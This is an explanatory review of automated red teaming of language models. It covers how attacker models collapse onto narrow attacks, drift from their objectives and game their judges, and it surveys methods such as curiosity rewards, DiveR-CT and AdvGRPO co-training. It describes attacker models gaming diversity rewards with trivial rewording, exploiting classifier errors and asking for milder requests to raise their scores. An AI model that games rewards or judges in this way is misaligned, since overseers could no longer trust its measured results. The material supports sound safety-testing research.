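# Objective drift and diversity collapse in language model agents running long adversarial loops

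## How adversarial loops work and how they go wrong

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system on purpose, usually on behalf of its makers, to find its weaknesses before a hostile party does. The name comes from Cold War military simulations, in which red stood for the enemy and blue for the home side. Computer security adopted the term and AI developers borrowed it from there, according to *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, an essay from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The US standards agency NIST defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Much of the testing of language models consists of writing prompts and reading the responses. CSET warns that a model is not necessarily safe because it has been red teamed, since organisations differ in what they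 try and in how much skill they can bring to it.

People do this work slowly, and developers now give much of it to other language models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained for the job, which sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. On a replica of an earlier red-teaming challenge, the model found working attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of the scenarios, while human red-teamers did so in 13 percent. Automated runs can continue for hundreds or thousands of rounds, during which the attacking model may settle into variants of a single attack or drift from its original task.

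### The parts of a loop

An adversarial loop repeats a cycle in which an attacker makes an attempt, a target responds, a judge scores the result, and the score shapes the next attempt. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, built a small one from open models. The attacker writes a message meant to get the target to comply with a request it should refuse. A classifier reads the answer and returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one, and a training step then makes messages like the successful ones more likely. In this experiment, the target also trains on the attacks that succeeded against it. A target that is being trained is called a defender.

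Loops differ most in the feedback step, and in particular in where they store what the attacker has learned.

Reinforcement learning stores it in the attacker's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, write the core of the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi,\; y\sim p(\cdot|x)}\,[R(y)]$$

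where π is the attacker, x a prompt it writes, p the target, y the target's response, and R(y) a score for how unwanted that response is. A further term usually penalises the attacker for straying from natural language. After each update the individual attempts can be thrown away. What remains is a changed tendency to write some prompts and not others.

Evolutionary search can work without changing the model's weights. It stores attempts in an archive, picks some as starting points and has a language model rewrite them. Its preference for higher-scoring candidates is called selection pressure. Rainbow Teaming, a method from 2024, is a form of quality-diversity search, which keeps the best solution found in each of many categories instead of a single overall winner.

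An agent can also read what it has already tried. In *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the attacker writes an attack to a file, calls a tool that runs the defender on it, reads the defender's reaction and edits the file. With the attacker's weights fixed, attempts made in sequence succeeded more often than the same number of independent attempts, especially as the number of queries grew. This memory lasts only while it fits in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read when producing its next output, so a long run needs notes or summaries. GPT-Red itself uses two of these stores, reading its own attempts within an episode and adjusting its weights through reinforcement learning between episodes.

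### Collapse, drift and gaming

Suppose an agent must find arithmetic errors in a calculator program. Each round, it submits a sum and the answer it expects, and the judge counts a success whenever the calculator displays something else.

Diversity collapse is a sustained fall in how much an attacker's attempts differ from one another. The agent discovers that the calculator mishandles division of negative numbers, and from round 50 on it submits −7 ÷ 2, then −9 ÷ 2, then −11 ÷ 2. Every success is a real error, which is what the agent was asked to find, so the objective has not drifted and the score is accurate, but the successes reveal very little that is new.

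Objective drift, which many papers call goal drift, is movement of an agent's behaviour away from its assigned objective during a run. Here the agent starts remarking on the colour of the buttons, then proposes a new layout, then drafts a user manual. Its output is as varied as anyone could ask for, and it finds no errors. (Researchers have measured drift in agents running a simulated trading fund, among other settings.)

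Proxy gaming means raising the measured score without achieving what its designers wanted it to measure. The agent submits 2 + 2 and gives 5 as the answer it expects. The calculator displays 4, and the judge records a success. The agent can do this with infinitely many different sums, so gaming does not require diversity collapse. It does not require drift either, because an agent can game the judge from the first round without changing over time. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a deliberately silly criterion of the same type, which counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". The rule is precise, but an attacker could satisfy it repeatedly by asking about tropical flowers.

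The failures can still occur together, and one can hide another. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined two published attackers trained by reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer and PISmith. RL-Hammer's designers had tried giving it extra reward for attacks that differed from one another in wording. It earned the bonus by changing letter case or adding irrelevant text at the front, while its underlying strategy stayed the same. This proxy gaming of the diversity score hid the collapse in strategy. Designers can block some kinds of gaming directly. Wallace and colleagues, for example, give zero reward to an attack that breaks the rules of the scenario, such as by altering parts of the defender's session that no realistic adversary could reach.

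Diversity can collapse even when the judge makes no errors. When the reward depends only on success, a repeated attack earns as much as a new one and is more likely to succeed. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found that attacks close to earlier winners succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than attacks close to earlier failures. In the first run of Tava's original experiment, the success rate alone would not have revealed the collapse. The attacker's first-try success rose from 4 to 73 percent while the average distance between its attacks fell from 0.221 to 0.143, and by the end one style accounted for 79 percent of its successes.

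### What the usual measures miss

Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of assigned objectives, that the judge counts as successful. These rates can differ widely. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁹², about 98 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues took the number 392 from a published comparison that gave one method 392 tries per objective and its rival one, and reported success rates of 89 and 31 percent, respectively. They also sent plain requests to Llama 2 7B up to 50 times each, with no attack technique and highly random sampling, and reached 83 percent. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had reached 88 percent on the same model, though with a different judge.

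Judges make mistakes too, and the mistakes need not cancel. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of true successes that the judge accepts and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. Take α = 0.5. A judge with rates of 0.9 and 0.3 reports 60 percent; one with 0.76 and 0.16 reports 46. Both are right 80 percent of the time. A single judge can have different error rates on different targets, so two equally vulnerable models may appear to differ by 14 points.

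A success rate, even a perfect one, doesn't show how much the successes differ from each other. *Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) introduced Self-BLEU, a common measure of this diversity. BLEU scores a text by the short word sequences it shares with reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each text in a collection against the others and averages the scores, so a higher value means less diversity.

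But different words can carry the same content. For *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) asked people to write sets of replies to a question about what someone had missed in the first 20 minutes. One set ranges from "pretty much everything" to "why do you even care?", while another offers five phrasings of "not much". Both sets vary their wording, and measures based on word sequences were poor at telling such sets apart. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey, cites reports that Self-BLEU is weak at detecting mode collapse, an older name for a generator getting stuck on a narrow range of outputs. Self-BLEU also depends on how the text is divided. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) compares a model's output before and after nine generations of self-training. When the text was cut at line breaks, Self-BLEU barely moved, and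 in no consistent direction. It fell every time when the same text was cut into windows of 50 word pieces, which would normally indicate more diversity. Yet the number of distinct items had dropped by about two fifths, and the remaining items were used more evenly.

Mean pairwise cosine distance tries to get at meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. For n texts with embeddings e₁ to eₙ, the measure is

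$$D=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\bigr)$$

In Tevet and Berant's tests, measures based on neural language models detected differences in content better than word overlap did, and human raters did better than either. But text length can distort measured distance. Tava found that long attacks were closer together than short ones even before training, and training made attacks longer. In the first run, distance fell by 36 percent overall but by 28 percent among pairs of similar length. He et al. point out that task details, such as email addresses and account numbers, can also dominate the similarity of whole texts and hide the strategy they share.

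Category coverage is a blunter measure that counts how many styles from a list the attacker has succeeded in at least once. It is the easiest measure to interpret, but also the one that depends most on how the list was written. A style missing from the list cannot count, an attack that combines two styles may receive one label, and a single lucky success counts as much as fifty. A model usually assigns the labels. Tava assigned each successful attack to the nearest of seven short descriptions, using the same embeddings used for the distances, so the two measures were not independent checks on each other.

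### Ninety successes against sixty

In a hypothetical example, three attackers make 100 attempts each, with twelve possible attack styles. The narrow attacker succeeds 90 times, always in the same style. The broad attacker succeeds 60 times, five times in each style. The lopsided attacker also succeeds 60 times, 49 times in one style and once in each of the other eleven. For illustration, the distance between two attacks is 0.1 if they share a style and 0.3 if they don't.

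| | Narrow | Broad | Lopsided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Styles with a success | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Effective number of styles | 1.0 | 12.0 | 2.5 |
| Mean distance between successes | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

The effective number of styles is e^H, where H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ and pₖ is the share of successes in style k. It equals the actual number of styles when successes are spread evenly across them, and approaches 1 when one style accounts for nearly all successes.

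Success rate ranks the narrow attacker first because every success counts equally, whatever its style. Coverage ranks it last because 89 of its 90 successes add no new style. The effective number distinguishes the broad attacker from the lopsided one, which coverage alone cannot do. Mean distance ranks these three attackers sensibly but can easily mislead. An attacker with only two styles, used equally and 0.6 apart, would score 0.35, higher than the broad attacker with its twelve styles. Hong and colleagues likewise note that a small set of very dissimilar attacks can be diverse and still leave most of the attack space uncovered.

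Which attacker is better depends on the use. An intruder needs only one attack that works, so the narrow attacker is better for that purpose. A tester wants a list of things to repair, and the narrow attacker supplies one finding with 89 confirmations. The tester also can't tell from the run whether the target resists the other eleven styles or never faced them. The difference is even greater when the attacks are used to train a defender. If training closed exactly the styles it contained, the narrow attacker's data would leave eleven styles open, while the broad attacker's would leave none. Real training surely generalises a little beyond its examples, so this example exaggerates the difference, but there is some evidence that the effect is real.

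He and colleagues ran two attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 tasks involving prompt injection, the hiding of instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone else. PISmith broke 68.75 percent of the tasks at least once, and RL-Hammer broke 33.39 percent. They then used reinforcement learning to train a defender on each attacker's successes and tested both defenders with three unfamiliar attack methods. Against the most effective of these, the defender trained on PISmith's larger collection of successes failed 47.5 percent of the time, while the defender trained on RL-Hammer's failed 27.5 percent of the time.

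This reversal rests on 40 test tasks, with 19 failures against 11. In the experiment's three other pairings of target model and training method, PISmith's data produced the weaker defender twice and the stronger one once, but the gaps were only one or two tasks. He et al. consider missing coverage a likely but not settled explanation. In their analysis, both attackers soon stopped adding strategies that helped explain a separate set of attacks, so the experiment compared two narrow attackers. The more robust defender also completed fewer ordinary tasks with no attack present, 54.64 against 60.82 percent. OpenAI cautions that a model that does less is naturally harder to attack, which may account for some of the robustness.

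*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports a more direct comparison, in which the same attacker was trained with and without a reward term that favours diversity. The term slightly lowered success on familiar kinds of attack objective and raised it on unfamiliar ones. With other settings, including those that had worked best without the term, adding it made training fail altogether, and the paper's authors could not explain why.

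## Curiosity-driven red teaming: paying an attacker for novelty

Early attackers trained by reinforcement learning already showed diversity collapse. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher write questions for a chatbot built on the same model, while a smaller classifier scored the chatbot's replies for offensiveness. Before any training, 3.7 percent of half a million questions drew an offensive reply. Reinforcement learning raised the rate above 40 percent, but 78 percent of the trained attacker's questions contained the word "invisible". The attacker kept asking what someone would do if they were invisible because that question worked well.

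This happened despite a penalty that Perez and colleagues added to keep the attacker from converging on a single question. The 40 percent figure came from the weakest penalty they tried. With the strongest, the attacker's questions were about as varied and as effective as those written by paid human adversaries, so the penalty preserved diversity but made attacks succeed considerably less often.

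### What the penalty preserves

The penalty charges the attacker for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy of itself from before reinforcement learning. The full objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[R(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_x\pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

Here R(x) is the average score of the target's replies to prompt x, and β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference. The KL divergence is zero when each prompt has the same probability under both models, and it grows as the two distributions become more different.

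It is possible to solve for the best attacker exactly, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does so in a few lines. The probabilities must sum to 1, so the derivation adds a Lagrange multiplier λ for that condition and sets the derivative with respect to each π(x) to zero:

$$R(x)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

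Solving for log π(x) and exponentiating gives

$$\pi^*(x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

For any two prompts a and b, therefore,

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

If a and b are equally good, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. An attacker that asked about ghosts twice as often as about money would still do so after training if both topics worked equally well. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) also concludes that every prompt the reference model could produce keeps some probability, so the exact optimum can't collapse completely.

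With a small β, though, the optimum itself gives very little probability to attacks that are only slightly worse than the best. Hong and colleagues, whose 2024 method is the main subject here, used β = 0.001 with scores between 0 and 1. At that setting, a lead of 0.02 in average score multiplies one prompt's odds over another by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. The slightly worse prompt would probably never appear in the 100,000 prompts of one of their longer runs.

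The optimum retains equally good attacks, so if any of them disappear, the training process must be the cause. Suppose two attacks each make up half of a batch of 20 and both succeed a quarter of the time. By luck, one might succeed four times and the other once. The update then favours the first, so the next batch contains more of it and it has more chances to be rewarded again. Only the KL penalty pulls the shares back, and its pull is weak when β is small. An attack that stops appearing in the batches can't be rewarded.

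### How small advantages compound

Real attacks rarely have exactly equal success rates, and small differences compound quickly. Suppose three types of attack start with equal shares of the attacker's attempts and succeed 30, 25 and 20 percent of the time. Each round, a new attacker learns to copy the previous one's successes, so each type's new share is proportional to its old share times its success rate.

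| Round | Best type | Middle type | Worst type | Effective number of types | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 3.0 | 25.0% |
| 5 | 65.2% | 26.2% | 8.6% | 2.3 | 27.8% |
| 10 | 84.8% | 13.7% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 29.2% |
| 20 | 97.4% | 2.5% | 0.03% | 1.1 | 29.9% |

After 20 rounds the best type holds about 97 percent. The attacker has given up nearly all its variety for a gain of five percentage points in success. (Training methods used in practice take smaller and noisier steps, so a round here doesn't correspond to any fixed number of updates. The advantage that Tava measured for attacks resembling earlier winners would compound in a similar way.)

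A KL penalty would stop this process at a point that depends on β. With β = 0.1, the optimum for these three types is roughly 51, 31 and 19 percent, and the overall success rate is 26.6 percent. That keeps most of the variety, but the attacker is hardly better than when it started. With β = 0.001, the best type's share is essentially 100 percent. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse, while the KL term only opposes it and needs careful tuning. The paper's alternative divides the reward for each outcome by that outcome's probability, so common outcomes get less reward. In the example this would settle at shares of 40, 33 and 27 percent, in proportion to the success rates.

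### Hong and colleagues' three additions

Hong and colleagues also pay less for what is common, but they measure commonness against the attacker's whole history. They borrowed the idea from curiosity-driven exploration, a family of methods that reward a learning agent for reaching situations it has not met before. Their objective keeps the reward and the KL penalty and adds three terms:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[R(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\lambda_E\log\pi(x)+\lambda_B B_{\text{BLEU}}(x)+\lambda_C B_{\text{cos}}(x)\Bigr]$$

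The first addition, −λ_E log π(x), is an entropy bonus. It gives a higher reward to prompts that the attacker was unlikely to write, and its average is proportional to the entropy, or randomness, of the attacker's output. It pulls the attacker towards a uniform distribution over all possible texts, whereas the KL penalty pulls it towards the reference model. If the reference model is bad at red teaming, an attacker that stays close to it will be bad too.

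B_BLEU rewards novel wording. It is the negative of a prompt's Self-BLEU score, computed against every prompt generated so far in training, so reusing short word sequences from earlier prompts lowers the attacker's reward.

B_cos does the same for meaning:

$$B_{\text{cos}}(x)=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x'\in\mathcal{X}}\cos\bigl(\phi(x),\phi(x')\bigr)$$

where 𝒳 is the set of earlier prompts and φ the embedding model. (The published formula has a plain sum. But Hong and colleagues describe the reward as bounded, which fits an average.)

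Unlike the entropy bonus, the two novelty rewards depend on the attacker's earlier prompts. An attacker that keeps cycling through the same ten prompts has the same entropy in round 1,000 as in round 1, but its novelty falls as copies accumulate in the history. In the three-type example, a novelty reward would lower the value of the best type as its share grew, until the other two became competitive again.

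### Results against four targets

The attacker in all the experiments was GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, tiny even by 2024 standards. Hong and colleagues compared their method with four others. Two did not train the attacker. One of these asked it for provocative prompts, and the other also showed it examples that had worked. The third method was reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, as in Perez and colleagues. The fourth, from *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023), added a diversity term based on distances between the target model's embeddings of the prompts in a batch.

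In the first task, the attacker added a few words to the opening of a film review, and a GPT-2 model continued the text. A hate-speech classifier scored the continuations. All the methods trained by reinforcement learning succeeded at similar rates over three runs each, but the curiosity-driven attacker's prompts varied much more in wording and meaning.

Hong and colleagues next attacked two models trained to follow instructions, a version of GPT-2 and the seven-billion-parameter Dolly. Here curiosity improved success as well as diversity. They suggest that effective prompts were harder to find in this task, so exploring helped. In the examples they print from Dolly, seven of the nine prompts from ordinary reinforcement learning are the same question, apart from one capital letter.

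The diversity term from Casper and colleagues did little to increase the variety of prompts. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the term rewarding varied responses, which an attacker can get by repeating the same prompt. That doesn't quite match the original description, in which the term measures distances between prompts. Another possible reason is that the term compares prompts only within a batch, so an attacker could earn the reward by repeating the same varied batch.

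The last target was LLaMA2-7b-chat, which Meta had trained extensively to avoid toxic replies. Meta had reported a toxicity rate of 0 percent for the model on a standard set of prompts. The curiosity-driven attacker found 196 prompts whose replies the classifier counted as toxic.

### Why more randomness did not help much

Hong and colleagues also tried simply raising β, which increased diversity but reduced success. No value they tested matched their method on both. The small example above has the same trade-off.

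Raising the sampling temperature flattens the probabilities from which a model picks each next word. Even at a temperature of 2.0, ordinary reinforcement learning produced less variety than the curiosity-driven attacker did at 0.7. One likely reason is that training can undo the change. A model samples words with probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where z is its raw score for a word and T is the temperature. If T doubles, the model can recover its original probabilities by learning to double its scores.

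The entropy bonus alone slightly improved success and variety of meaning but left variety of wording unchanged. This is surprising if one looks only at the exact optimum. With both a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda_E)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x)}{\beta+\lambda_E}\right)$$

Hong and colleagues set the weight of the entropy bonus, λ_E, to 0.01, ten times their β. With this bonus, a lead of 0.02 in score should multiply the odds by about 6 at the optimum, instead of the 500 million expected without it. In practice the bonus changed little, which suggests that training ended far from the optimum and that the narrowing happened on the way. Raising the weight to 1.0 was no solution either, because it considerably reduced success.

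Each novelty reward, by contrast, increased diversity. The reward for new wording also increased variety of meaning, even though it doesn't measure meaning. Using all three additions together worked best.

### DiveR-CT: success as a requirement

Hong and colleagues warned that the novelty weights need tuning, since a large weight can drown out the actual objective. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, changed the problem so that there is less to balance. A tester hardly cares whether a classifier gives a harmful reply 0.83 or 0.96, they argue, so an attacker shouldn't spend effort on the difference. Their attacker maximises diversity on condition that its average score for unsafe replies reaches a threshold τ:

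$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[D(x)-\lambda\,(\tau-S(y))\bigr]$$

D(x) collects the novelty rewards, the entropy bonus and the KL penalty, and S(y) is the classifier's score for the reply. During training, the weight λ rises automatically while the average score is below τ, which makes success more important. Once the score passes τ, λ falls and variety counts for more. A second requirement of the same kind keeps the prompts readable.

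Zhao and colleagues also found a flaw in the embedding reward. Suppose the history holds 10,000 prompts and the attacker writes an unusual one, with an average similarity of 0.1 to the rest. Its reward is −0.1. If the attacker then writes the same prompt again, the average similarity rises only to 0.10009, so the copy gets almost the same reward as the original. In general, the added penalty for one repetition is at most about 2/t after t prompts, which goes to zero as training continues. The attacker can therefore find an unusual prompt and keep repeating it.

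Their replacement compares a prompt only with its 16 nearest neighbours in the history. If the unusual prompt has a similarity of 0.4 to each of these, its reward starts at −0.4. Once the history contains 16 copies of the prompt, all its nearest neighbours are copies, and the reward has dropped to −1, the minimum.

Zhao and colleagues compared plain reinforcement learning, Hong and colleagues' method and DiveR-CT, using the same number of training steps for each and small GPT-2 models as both attacker and target. They tuned the settings so that the methods had similar success rates.

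| | Attack success rate | Variety of wording (1 − Self-BLEU) | Variety of meaning (Vendi score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| Hong and colleagues' method | 86.8% | 0.570 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, τ = 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.746 | 0.110 |
| Hong and colleagues' method, lower weight on success | 69.2% | 0.802 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, τ = 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.834 | 0.123 |

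The Vendi score calculates an effective number of distinct items from their similarities, much as e^H does from category shares, and is reported here on the paper's own scale. Adding novelty rewards produces by far the largest increase in variety of wording and lowers the success rate by less than two points. DiveR-CT adds a modest further gain in variety of wording at the lower success rate and a substantial gain in variety of meaning at both rates. Both of its changes seem to contribute, because giving Hong and colleagues' method the nearest-neighbour reward raised its scores, but not to DiveR-CT's level.

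The self-adjusting weight mattered more against stronger targets. When Zhao and colleagues tested Hong and colleagues' method on Llama-2 and Llama-3 chat models, leaving its weight on success at the default, its success rate fell sharply. DiveR-CT kept a higher success rate and remained more diverse. The comparison is a little unfair because Zhao and colleagues chose DiveR-CT's threshold for these targets but did not retune Hong and colleagues' method. However, the advantage they claim for DiveR-CT is that it needs less retuning.

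### A general-purpose attacker

The attackers described so far choose their own topics, and any toxic reply counts as a success. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, published by NVIDIA researchers in April 2026, describes an attacker that is given its goal as an instruction in plain language. A large model first expands each goal into specific examples, ways of presenting the request and a checklist for judging replies. The attacker, Qwen3-8B, then trains on 36,220 such assignments, and another model judges the replies against the checklists.

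The best version succeeded 85 percent of the time on goals it had trained on, compared with 33.9 percent for the untrained model. On held-out goals, where separate detection programs scored success, it succeeded 29.4 percent of the time, compared with 20.9 percent for the untrained model. A version trained against a different target did better on the held-out goals, at 37.8 percent.

Much of this attacker's variety comes from the varied assignments it is given. After training without a diversity term, its successful attacks were only slightly less varied than the untrained model's, a much smaller loss than the collapse Perez and colleagues saw.

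The researchers then added a term that rewards distance from a fixed set of attacks generated by the untrained model. Unlike in Hong and colleagues' reward, the attacker's own attempts never join the comparison set, so an attacker could move away from its starting point once and then repeat itself without losing any reward.

The diversity term still improved success on held-out goals in one setting, with Qwen3-8B as target and judge and one pass through the training data, and the attacks became more varied. Training collapsed with Gemma-3-12b as target and judge and three passes. Each result comes from a single run, and the settings differ in target, judge and length of training, so we can't tell which difference was responsible. The reward weighting is an obvious possible cause. The paper's appendix gives the reward for a successful attack in these runs as 0.2 (the main text has 1.0 for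 its best model) and weights the diversity term equally with success. Similarity between embeddings can vary by more than 0.2, so variety may sometimes have earned more reward than success, although the run that went well used the same values.

### Whether the variety is worth having

An objection to all these methods is that an attacker will find the easiest way to be different. There is evidence both that it may reword one attack endlessly and that it may produce prompts that are novel but pointless.

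The clearest case of pointless novelty is in Hong and colleagues' results against LLaMA2. Their paper prints four of the 196 successful prompts in its main table. One asks what a child can do for a parent. The model politely answers that the question doesn't make sense, and the classifier gives this reply an 85 percent probability of being toxic. The other three replies are just as polite, with scores from 51 to 94 percent. These are classifier errors, and a search that rewards novelty is good at finding them because classifiers are more likely to go wrong on strange inputs. The count of 196 is therefore an upper limit on the number of real failures in that run. The search's measured advantage over 16 people, who each tried to provoke the model for five minutes and never got a score above 50 percent, is also an upper limit, since the people were presumably looking for replies that really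 were toxic.

Maximising success, like rewarding novelty, can lead an attacker to exploit the judge. Zhao and colleagues scored each method's attacks with a second classifier that was not used in training. Plain reinforcement learning's success rate fell the most under this classifier. When DiveR-CT and Hong and colleagues' method were matched for success on the training classifier, DiveR-CT did better on the second. This fits the idea that an attacker has less reason to exploit a classifier's errors if it stops trying to raise its success rate once that rate is good enough, though the two toxicity classifiers may well share some mistakes.

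Embeddings mostly capture topic, so a novelty reward based on them gives an attacker a large reward for applying an old strategy to a new subject. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of attack prompts using two embedding models and two lists of strategies. In one of the four combinations of model and list, prompts with the same harmful request and the same strategy had an average similarity of 0.717. Changing only the strategy lowered it to 0.649, while changing only the request lowered it to 0.347. Across all four combinations, a new request lowered similarity between two and five times as much as a new strategy did.

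Whether that is superficial depends on the purpose. Someone checking a chatbot for toxic replies may well want every subject covered. But the trick matters more than the subject when training a defence against prompt injection, and in that setting He and colleagues found that rewarding varied text left the underlying strategy unchanged. Both groups responded by measuring differences in strategy. Song and colleagues remove the request from the embedding before comparing prompts, and give no diversity reward to attacks below a threshold of effectiveness. He and colleagues break successful attacks down into recurring components and reward an attack that the components found so far can't account for. Their defenders then failed at most 10 percent of the time against adaptive attacks on one benchmark, but the researchers had also changed how the defender trains, so the result can't be attributed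 to the reward alone.

Rewarding novelty can also weaken the attack too much. In *ToxiPrompt*, Lee and Lee (2026) re-tested Hong and colleagues' method on Llama-3.2-1B, a newer model, and it came last of five methods in both toxicity and variety of wording. Three human raters also judged its most harmful replies the mildest of the five. Lee and Lee were comparing it with their own method, which trains first for variety and then for toxicity, and baselines in such comparisons rarely get the most careful tuning. Still, the result agrees with the drop Zhao and colleagues saw on stronger targets, and with the original warning about weights.

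The best evidence in favour of novelty rewards comes from training the target model to refuse the attacks they produce. Zhao and colleagues paired the successful prompts from each method with refusals, mixed them with ordinary instructions in a fixed ratio, and trained the GPT-2 target on the result. On three collections of attacks from other sources, the model trained on DiveR-CT's prompts was the most resistant, followed by the one trained on prompts from Hong and colleagues' method, and then the one trained on prompts from plain reinforcement learning. General ability stayed about the same. The target was a very small model and the attacks were requests for toxic text, so the ranking may not carry over to modern agents. But the target would have learned little from reworded versions of the same attacks, so at least some of the added variety must have gone beyond wording.

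## Training an attacker and a defender together: where the narrowing starts

Zhao and colleagues trained their target once, after the search for attacks was over. In co-training, the attacker and the defender learn in alternation, so the defender can block a frequently used attack while the attacker is still learning. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the attacker narrows mainly because of how it learns from its own successes, and that an adapting defender slows this narrowing. Blocking attacks could push the attacker to keep finding new ones, or it could leave only a few that still work, but the experiments suggest that neither is the main effect on diversity.

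### How GRPO scores an attempt

Most of these experiments use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Some older methods train a second model, called a critic, to predict how much reward to expect. The critic is typically as large as the model it assists, and GRPO does without it, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and their average score serves as the expectation. The advantage of attempt i is

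$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ the mean reward of the group and σ_r the standard deviation.

Suppose an attacker makes eight attempts at one objective and two succeed. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The successes lie 0.75 above the mean and the failures 0.25 below it, so the variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The training step makes the text of the successes more probable and the text of the failures less probable, in proportion to these advantages.

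The size of the advantages depends on how common success is. A lone success among eight attempts gets +2.65, and each failure gets −0.38. With seven successes, each success gets +0.38 and the lone failure gets −2.65. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group.

The formula does not compare attacks with each other, so a repeated success earns as much as a new one. The same is true of any reward for success alone. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) proved that, on reasoning problems with right and wrong answers, a model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that spreads its answers evenly over all the correct ones. The reward therefore does not determine which of these models training produces, and Lochab and colleagues argue that training favours concentration.

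An example with attack styles illustrates their argument. In a group of eight attempts, four use style A and succeed, two use style B and succeed, and two use other styles and fail. Each success has an advantage of 0.58. In a simple model of the attacker, a style's raw score rises in proportion to the sum of its advantages, which is 2.31 for A and 1.15 for B. A's lead over B therefore grows, even though B works just as well. In a toy problem with three correct answers, Lochab and colleagues found that GRPO gave nearly all the probability to the answer that started out most likely. When all three started out equally likely, it favored an arbitrary one.

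*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) reaches the milder conclusion that GRPO preserves the ratio between two correct answers on average, and that only random sampling changes it. The two analyses probably disagree because they model differently how an answer's advantage changes its probability. In both, however, GRPO does nothing to protect an answer that is becoming rare.

### AdvGRPO and its guards against drift

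In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train both an attacker and a defender. Their method, AdvGRPO, first trains the attacker alone against a fixed GPT-4.1, which also serves as the judge. The attacker then faces a smaller defender, Qwen2.5-7B, and the two take turns learning, ten steps at a time. Without the attacker's initial training, the defender dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones. Half of the defender's tasks are harmless requests that it should answer, so it can't win by refusing everything.

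An attacker with a difficult objective has an easy way to raise its success rate: it can ask for something milder that the defender will grant. This would be objective drift, and AdvGRPO has several guards against it. The judge marks the defender's response from 0 to 10 for how well it serves the assigned objective (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d). The attack reward is

$$\frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}$$

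A detailed, harmful answer to some other question has an *a* close to zero, so it gets almost no reward. The attacker's message gets a separate reward of the same form, which multiplies a score for faithfulness to the objective by the scores for coherence and for following the assigned strategy. A message with full marks for coherence and strategy but 1 out of 10 for faithfulness gets a reward of 0.1.

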